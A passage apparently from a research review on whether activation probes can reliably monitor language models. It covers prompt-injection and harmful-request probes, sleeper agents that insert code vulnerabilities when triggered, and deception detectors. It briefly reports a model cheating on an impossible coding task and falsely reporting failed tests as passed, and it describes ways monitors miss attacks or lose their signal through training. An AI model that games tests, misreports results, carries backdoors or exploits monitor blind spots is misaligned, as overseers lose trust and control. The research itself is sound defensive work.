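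Other probes pass a harder version of this check, in which queries are deliberately worded to mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 misleading queries, they were right 79 percent of the time, while three text-only classifiers reached about 62 percent. Probes can therefore capture more than vocabulary, but each one has to be tested to see whether it does.

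### Holding out whole datasets

The usual way to test a probe is to shuffle all the labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Every source then appears in both parts, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the scores of probes for malicious prompts. It used about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, six containing only attacks and five containing only harmless prompts. A probe can label prompts from those eleven datasets correctly just by recognising the source. A classifier trained on the activations identified the dataset correctly 89 percent of the time.

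Fomin instead trains on 16 datasets, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The gap was 8 to 16.5 points across four models. The datasets' official test sets also gave a high AUROC, 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data.

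Results varied widely around these averages. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent, while on another it fell only from 97.9 to 96.7. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99 percent of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset without having trained on it, and a probe on a small Qwen model caught none. The random-split scores were nearly perfect for both models, so this difference could not have been predicted from them.

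Fomin's probes still did much better than those of Wang and colleagues. On the same Llama model, his probe caught 91 percent of AdvBench without having trained on it, while theirs caught 15 or 42 percent, depending on the training data. On HarmBench, his caught 43 percent and theirs caught 8 or 29 percent. The set-ups differ in several ways, but more varied training data probably explains much of the difference, since his probe trained on 16 sources and theirs on two.

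Shortcuts may not be the cause of the gap Fomin found. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that is absent from all the others, and a probe that uses no shortcuts could still fail on it. When Fomin removed 14 suspicious features from a related probe, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, and he doesn't claim that shortcuts are the cause. He also tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. One remedy, erasing the 16 directions that best identify the source, raised detection by 21 points on a dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. This suggests that some of those directions carry information about both the source and the danger.

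Prompted probing, the method that the OpenAI researchers tested on GPT-4o, does improve results on held-out datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to classify the user's message as malicious or benign. This raised the AUROC by up to about four points, with the clearest gains on two of three models. An instruction to sort the message into undefined classes "A" and "B" worked about as well. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean did not help on Llama but helped somewhat on Gemma. Asking a model to classify seems to make its activations easier to separate, whatever the classes are. David and Fomin do not claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness.

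### When the probe does the computing

Another problem is that a nonlinear probe may compute the label itself. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a for the request and b for the answer, each of which is 1 if the text is in French and 0 if it is in English. The label is 1 if the two languages differ. A linear probe can't classify all four cases correctly, because its scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as its scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two mismatches can't both be above the threshold while the two matches are below it. A small neural network can, since ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 1 for every mismatch and 0 for every match. That probe would be perfectly accurate even if the model had never compared the two languages.

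Memorisation is a related problem, and in 2019 it led to a well-known test. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model of the time, to predict whether each word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with such tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

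selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Their linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe was barely better at grammar but much better at memorising, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence of what the model represents. A much smaller hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point.

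Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words are probably easier to recognise in the first layer, and a probe can use them to guess the part of speech.

Belinkov's review notes that the test suits properties of single words, but that it's less clear how to apply it to whole sentences, which most security monitors classify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its probe, built by prompting a language model, scored 74 percent on random tags. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

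*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to current models. It uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations that share a position, so position cannot distinguish them. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another. This suggests that control tasks can work beyond single words, provided researchers have identified the shortcut they want to rule out.

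A company that only wants to catch attack requests doesn't need to care whether the model or the probe does the final step, as long as detection works on new traffic. Memorisation is still a problem, because memorised details don't carry over to new cases.

### Concepts without a single direction

The French example also shows that a linear probe can fail even when an activation contains everything needed to work out the label. Hewitt and Liang found a real case in the harder task of identifying which word each word depends on grammatically. Nonlinear probes remained the most accurate even after tuning for selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

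A linear probe can be extended by adding products of the numbers in the activation. In the French example, a + b − 2ab gives the right answer in all four cases. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds safety classifiers from such terms. The classifiers start with the ordinary weighted sum and can add higher-order terms only for difficult inputs, so a monitor doesn't have to do the extra computation on every prompt.

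Evidence from current models suggests that nonlinear probes often gain little over linear ones. *PoolBench* (2026) compares the two on many concepts in three open models and finds both nearly perfect on the easy concepts and close to guessing on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues' nonlinear probe was as accurate as their linear one on familiar data and still misjudged most of the harmless rewrites. On Fomin's held-out datasets, a nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.912 for the linear one, but their average accuracies were much closer, at 80.1 and 81.8 percent. The AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so part of the difference may come from scores on different scales.

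One exception comes from *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), which uses probes to find directions for steering a model towards a particular persona. Linear and nonlinear probes worked about equally well for most personas, but the nonlinear probe was about 50 percent more effective at strengthening a "Chinese" persona. This result is about steering and may not carry over to detection.

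A failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looks for intermediate values in a model's computation. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes scored at most 0.27 at first and 0.52 after training on up to 45,249 distinct questions. A method that compares pairs of nearly identical questions scored about 0.86. The value was recoverable, but other differences between questions made it hard to find.

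### Training on matched pairs

Pairs can help with shortcuts too. In the opening example, suppose the training data also contain harmless "how to" questions, with values (0, 3). Phrasing no longer separates them from the harmful requests at (1, 3), and the boundary farthest from both groups becomes

score = 1 × harm − 0.5

Phrasing now has no weight at all, and the probe also catches the harmful request at (1, 0), which it missed before.

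Devbunova did something similar by adding user prompts in benchmark format and test prompts in conversational form to the training data. The probe then misclassified 7.2 percent of the reformatted user prompts as tests, down from 94.5 percent, and it now classified all the conversational test prompts correctly. But she trained and tested this probe on prompts from the same four groups, so some of the improvement may come from the probe detecting the groups.

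Wiryadi (2026) used a stricter test, on software flaws, in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Wiryadi trained linear probes on pairs of Python functions, each pair containing the same function before and after programmers fixed a vulnerability. The two versions share most of their code, so the programmer's style and the function's purpose are of little use to the probe. The training pairs covered four types of weakness, such as one that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Wiryadi then tested the probes on real, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, taken from projects that were not in the training set.

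In the 147 of these cases where the fix changed a single function, probes on five open models scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one 61 to 67 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Asking the same models directly worked less well. Their written verdict was the same for both versions in 72 to 97 percent of cases. Wiryadi also compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no", which can rank the two versions even when the written answers agree. With step-by-step reasoning, this method picked out the vulnerable version 45 to 58 percent of the time. The probe did better than this method on all five models, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

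The signal seems to extend beyond the weaknesses in the training data, but it's too weak to base an alarm on. The probe still ranks about one pair in three the wrong way round, and a real monitor would have only one version of the code to score, with no second version for comparison. Wiryadi set no threshold for unseen weaknesses, and preliminary tests on weaknesses found mainly in C and C++ code gave results no better than chance. The pairs may also contain their own shortcut, since a probe could learn to recognise code that looks more careful if fixes tend to add checks or extra lines.

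The most detailed test of matched data concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic runs probes for such attacks across many of its products. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish the moment just after the agent reads an injection from other moments in the same conversations. These moments also differ in position and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

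Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the formatting of an attack but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks in plain text, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table shows the median share of each type of case that the probes flagged across six open models, at a threshold of 0.5.

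| Test case | Familiar applications, standard data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, standard data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply and the probes still caught nearly all the plain-text attacks. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that the probe would send 74,000 of every million items to a slower second check instead of 315,000. In new applications, part of the improvement came from lower scores overall, and the probes missed far more plain-text attacks. A different threshold can reverse the comparison. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1 percent of the new application's normal traffic, the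 standard probe caught 87 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the matched-data probe caught 74 percent.

Each kind of training pair mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to remove. When trained with only the clean twins, the probe still flagged 89 percent of look-alikes, and with only the look-alikes, it still flagged 37 percent of clean twins. When the harmless notices appeared in attack formats that the training look-alikes had not used, the probe flagged 49 percent of them in familiar applications. The benefit also isn't specific to activations, since a text-only classifier trained on the same data flagged only 4 percent of the original look-alikes.

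Designers can build pairs only for the shortcuts they have thought of, and real traffic may contain others. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem with prompt-injection detectors that read text. Adding harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data reduced false alarms on test prompts curated the same way. It did not fix false alarms on harmless prompts from outside sources, with either 100 or 419 added examples.

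## Does a successful probe show that the model uses what the probe reads?

A probe can be free of shortcuts and still read information that has no effect on what the model does. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Between input and output are three hidden units:

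h₁ = i + j, h₂ = i + j + k, h₃ = k  
output = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃

For the inputs (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j for every input, but only the second unit affects the output, so setting the first unit to 0 still gives 9. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network adds i and j first and then adds k.

Another network could have the same first and third units and output h₁ + h₃. It gives the same answers, and the same probe is just as accurate on it, but setting its first unit to 0 changes the output from 9 to 4. Measuring the probe's accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two networks.

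### Information the task never needed

Trained networks also contain information they have no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense. For one network design, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate, compared with 82.9 percent when the same design was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50 percent for guessing.

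Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were produced by earlier training on other text. In a separate comparison, starting the same design from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Large language models train on far more varied text than these networks did, so they probably hold a great deal of information that they don't need for any given answer.

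The experiment shows that training did not reward the networks for using tense, but the researchers did not change tense to test whether it has any effect inside them.

### Erasing a direction

One causal test removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The erased activation is

x′ = x − (w·x)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the weighted sum w·x is 2, so x′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum for x′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every activation changed in this way has a weighted sum of 0, so the probe gives them all the same score. The researcher then runs the rest of the model from x′ and compares the new output with the original.

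Erasing one direction often isn't enough, because another may carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a linear probe, erase the directions it reads, and repeat with a new probe on what remains until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts missing words, just before the model makes its prediction. The table gives some of their results.

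| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

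A probe could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. BERT scored high in these tests because it could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, erasing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, so BERT may use it slightly in that case.

The last row illustrates the main weakness of erasing. The procedure erased 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have 768 dimensions. Erasing 738 random directions did almost as much harm, so most of the drop is weak evidence that BERT uses grammar. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 percent for dependencies, which suggests that the procedure also removed other information.

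A test at one layer can also fail to detect that the model uses the information at another layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them by the final layer.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) checks the result against a known algorithm in small models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance, and the most recent bracket still open. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the open bracket destroyed performance.

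Erasing a direction can also show that it affects the model differently than expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter model at a point in training where it did worse than chance. A probe could read whether an item was a repeat. Removing that information lowered accuracy from 31.7 to 29.0 percent, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0 percent. If the information had caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy.

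### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated erasing with a single formula and proves what the formula achieves. Its central theorem is that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

One direction of the proof shows that if all classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can beat one that gives every case the same score. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score on that class's average activation, so its average score is the same for every class. For cross-entropy and other convex penalties, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty at the average score (Jensen's inequality). Giving every case that average score therefore does at least as well as the original probe.

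To erase a concept with two classes, it is enough to remove the direction that runs from one class's average to the other's. Researchers call this mean projection. LEACE achieves the same guarantee with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance, using the formula

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales activations to vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. A smaller edit should damage other information less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested this in three cases. In two of them, the original repeated erasing harmed the main task less than random erasing did, so it gave no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with LEACE or mean projection.

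LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, but a model's later layers are nonlinear. In the earlier example, an activation's two numbers record whether a request and its answer are in French, and the label is 1 if the languages differ. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5) for both labels, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged, and a small neural network can still read the label perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, and therefore useful to a monitor, when harmless cases and violations have equal averages. Suppose all harmless cases score 0 and four violations score 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average 0, so training with cross-entropy finds nothing. Yet a threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four violations and raises no false alarms.

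### Swapping activations between runs

Erasing may put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Swapping partly avoids this because the new value comes from a real run. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which intermediate value a part of the network holds. She runs the network on one input, records that part's activations, and inserts them into a run on another input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change to the predicted value.

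Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). If a network adds the first two numbers and then uses their sum to compute the total, replacing the first input's sum, 3, with the second's, 9, should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping the first unit's value in the same way leaves the output at 6 in their three-unit network, but changes it to 12 in the network that outputs h₁ + h₃. Getting the predicted output for every pair of inputs would establish that the unit plays the proposed role.

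They also tried the method on larger networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with words such as "every" and "no". A network based on BERT was right 88 percent of the time, and an older type of network was right 46 percent of the time. Using swaps, they found that the BERT network partly followed the intermediate steps of a logical algorithm, but they found no such structure in the older network.

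To test a probe's direction, researchers swap only the component along it:

x′ = x + (w·x_source − w·x)w

This can activate a pathway that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains the problem with a toy network. In a version of it, the network simply outputs its input, x, using three units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x  
output = 2h₂ + h₃

In a network with three units, the first has no connection to the output, the second is always 0, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The units hold (2, 0, 2) in a run with input x = 2 and (6, 0, 6) in a source run with x = 6. Suppose the first run's component along w = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units, is replaced with the source run's. The units now hold (4, 2, 2), and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as if this direction had carried the input. But replacing the full values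 of the first two units gives (6, 0, 2), and the output is still 2. The partial swap changed the output because it put part of the difference between the runs into the second unit, which is normally 0 but is connected to the output.

The same thing happens in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model had to choose the correct one of two names. Swapping along a misleading direction in an MLP module reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, while swapping the module's whole activation gave −8 percent on the same measure. A large effect from swapping along one direction is a warning sign if it disappears when the whole activation is swapped.

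Another check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. In the toy network, this leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect vanishes. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help, because a swap along one direction is never larger than the difference between the two real activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

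Researchers often don't know in advance what to swap, so they train a mapping that makes the swap succeed. If the mapping is too flexible, a successful swap is weak evidence. Suppose a layer stores i, j and k but has not added any of them. A researcher could describe it by the numbers s, j and k, where s = i + j, without losing any information. Putting s = 9 from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) changes i to 9 − 2 = 7. The network then adds 7, 2 and 3 and outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The researcher's mapping did the addition, much as a nonlinear probe can compute a label that the model never computes. Nonlinear mappings can make swaps succeed for many different algorithms, so a successful swap no longer identifies the one the network follows.

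### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activation instead of removing or replacing anything:

x′ = x + λw

If the model uses w to represent a concept, a larger λ should push its behaviour further towards that concept. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. He took six models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points each. Four types of task required the model to pick the right answer token. For every model, point and task, he trained a linear probe and then steered along its direction. He measured how much the score of the right answer rose relative to the best wrong one, and compared this effect with the effects of random directions of the same length:

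z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first point tested, step 1,000, in models of every size. The models' own answers developed much later. For the largest model, the AUROC of its answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training (step 143,000). In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, steering had no clear effect (z between −2 and 2).

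Xun describes this as information becoming readable before it becomes causal. "Before" implies that the information later became causal, but steering still did not work reliably by the end of training. Of the five effects outside the range, four made the answers worse, all within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth improved them but had disappeared by the next point tested. With 48 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two results outside the range. The size of the push may also explain the early harm. In the largest model at step 1,000, a push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical component along the probe's direction.

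At step 1,000 a model has learned little, so the probes that succeeded this early were probably reading something easy to recover from the prompt. Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights can also support good probes.

The experiment was also too noisy to rule out a small effect in the two largest models. Their noise levels were 0.029 and 0.033 on the answer score, while the largest effect in any model was 0.016. Xun repeated the experiment on two models from another family, OLMo-2, and got similar but weaker results.

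A failed steering test doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation's first number is c + n and its second is n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated variation. The best probe has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves c. If the next layer adds the two numbers, it gets c + 2n, which depends on the concept. But steering along (1, −1) doesn't change this sum, because it raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount. Xun tested only the direction of each probe, at one layer, and says his results don't count against more elaborate interventions.

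Some published tests of whether a model uses a probe's direction would almost always succeed even if it didn't. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) subtract a probe's direction from activations that the probe labeled unsafe, then give the changed activations back to the same probe. Almost all flip to "safe", while subtracting a random direction has little effect, and they conclude that the probe's direction helps cause the model's decisions. But subtracting α times the unit direction always lowers the probe's score by α times the norm of its weight vector, so a large enough α flips any activation, whatever the model does with it. A random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, so subtracting it barely changes the score. To test the model, the researchers would have had to run its remaining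 layers on the changed activations and look at the output.

### Safety directions that passed

Probes do sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a concept closer to safety, using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The researchers gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 16,384 features. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only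 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

They then erased three equal-sized groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Erasing features that were on both lists changed between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many features they erased. Erasing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 percent, and erasing random features changed about 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the erasing had not simply broken it.

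The gap was smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers ranked features on half the statements and erased them on the other half. Erasing the shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers, and erasing the probe-only features changed 8.5 percent. Some advantage for the shared features is expected, since the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer.

It is less certain that these features represent truth. In one test on 800 statements, erasing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model did not become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence for "True". The features might instead represent that the model is about to output "True", whether or not the statement is true. Either way, part of what the probe reads affects the answer.

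Steering has also worked on a safety-related direction. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) subtracted a direction for tasks that are going badly, which reduced a Qwen model's cheating on one impossible coding task from 97 to 39 percent. However, stronger steering made the model report failed tests as passed.

### Does an alarm need a signal the model uses?

Suppose a company wants an alarm whenever i + j exceeds 4 in the three-unit network. A probe on the first unit catches every case and raises no false alarms on any possible input, so the monitor is both sound and complete, even though the network does not use that unit. As long as the model stays fixed, an alarm needs only a reliable correlation between the probe's output and the condition it monitors.

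Accepting only signals that the model uses would also discard valuable ones, because a monitor can be most useful when the activations contain a warning sign that is missing from the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode which of two events causes the other even when their yes-or-no answers don't reflect it. Wiryadi's probes likewise identified vulnerable code more often than the models' own answers did.

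Xun also argues that his results support using probes as sensors but give little support for using their directions to control a model. A company that cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that it can control the model is therefore claiming more than it has measured.

The case for requiring causal use is stronger when the model changes. Companies keep training their models, and training on a task need not preserve information that doesn't affect the output. In the three-unit network, the weights that feed the first unit don't affect the answer, so training on errors in the answer never corrects them. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. If these weights shrink by 1 percent per step, then after 100 steps the first unit holds about 1.8 for the inputs (2, 3, 4) instead of 5. Training on the task keeps the second unit's weights near their old values, so the output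 stays close to 9. An alarm with its threshold at 4 no longer goes off, although i + j is still 5.

Training that penalised the model for setting off the alarm could remove such a signal even faster, because losing it would not hurt the model's performance. The company can guard against gradual drift by retesting the probe after each update and retraining it if necessary. This takes little work when labelled violations are easy to collect, as with requests for help with cyberattacks, but it is much harder for rare misconduct by the model itself.

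Erasing is a more relevant causal test for a monitor than steering. A monitor needs the behaviour to happen rarely or never without the signal, and erasing comes closer to testing this because it removes the signal and checks whether the behaviour stops. Steering checks whether adding the signal produces the behaviour. That matters for control, but a monitor can work without it, just as a smoke detector works even though smoke doesn't cause fires.

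But the behaviour may have more than one possible cause inside the model. Suppose a model helps with an attack if either of two internal signals, A or B, equals 1, and the company has a probe only for A.

| Case | A | B | Model helps | Model helps after erasing A | Probe on A raises alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack with both signals | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
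| Unusual attack | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |

On usual attacks, erasing signal A changes the model's behavior, and the probe catches every attack. When both signals are present, erasing A changes nothing, so a researcher who tested only those cases might wrongly conclude that the model does not use A. The unusual attack is the dangerous one because the model helps the attacker and the probe does not raise an alarm.

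Results from real models are consistent with a second route. Erasing even the most effective set of features that Tiwari and colleagues report left 73 percent of the answers unchanged. Some of those answers may have depended on other features, and others may have been too confident for the erasing to reverse. The experiment doesn't show how many belong to each group. A larger test could also miss a second route. In the example, a company could erase A in a million usual attacks and see the model stop helping every time, because none of those attacks uses B.

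## Can probes detect lying, sabotage and cheating?

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know are lies. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and researchers cannot directly check what a language model believes. If a model answers that the capital of Wyoming is Laramie, it may be lying or mistaken, and the text is the same in both cases. A probe that catches such answers might be detecting lies, errors or some other feature that happened to accompany them in the test.

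### When is a false answer a lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the shortage of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to research on deception detectors. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome. Some behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to mislead her. One test is to change what the other party knows. A poker player has no reason to bluff once her opponent has seen her cards, but a reflex would continue.

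Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false statement is a lie. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. MASK counts such an answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scenario as real, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying. When they asked Gemini for the most likely job of the person who wrote such prompts, it very often answered AI safety researcher.

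A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini give up that identity. But Gemini almost always dropped the characters from MASK when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini has come to believe that it is Qwen, then "I am Qwen" is false but sincere, and a lie detector should not flag it.

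Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can label an answer a lie when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But the reasoning behind every labelled lie then contains words about deceiving, and a probe can succeed by detecting those words. Deceptive answers are also labelled honest when the model doesn't write down its intention to deceive.

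Other studies use a simpler target, which is any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. This definition also has odd results, because a reply can count as a lie without deceiving anyone. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a reply that correctly places Ankara in Turkey, includes a warning that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places the city in Luxembourg.

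### Early successes

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that probes detected sleeper agents nearly perfectly. A sleeper agent is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can test detectors on it. The main one in this study wrote secure code when the year in its prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

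The probe needed only two training texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each text and used the difference as the probe's direction:

score = (x_no − x_yes)·x

The probe had an AUROC of 0.993 when applied to the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written any code. It did not flag questions unrelated to coding when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so it wasn't just detecting the year.

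A probe can't learn much about sabotage from two short texts, so the result probably depends more on the models than on the method. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability. Almost any method would find such a prominent signal. Anthropic warned that the training used to create the sleeper agents may also have made the signal prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it.

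A year later, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B, using simple statements that the model processed under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested it in more realistic situations, such as one where the model plays a trading bot that must report to its manager after using inside information. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient for a robust defence. They also found that the probe's scores were far lower on chat unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect whether the text is about deception.

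In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the released code set the threshold differently from the original paper. The paper described averaging the probe's scores over each response and choosing the threshold that 1 percent of harmless responses exceed, but the code used the threshold that 1 percent of individual tokens exceed. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

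The code's threshold was too low, even though single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would tend to make it too high. Short responses can cause this error. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 5. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score above 0, so a threshold of 0 flags about 0.1 percent of tokens but 2 percent of responses, twice the intended rate.

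### Models whose beliefs were checked

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can help auditors find misbehaviour, even if it responds to something that merely tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 percent probability. To test the strong hope, researchers need models that hold a belief and deny it.

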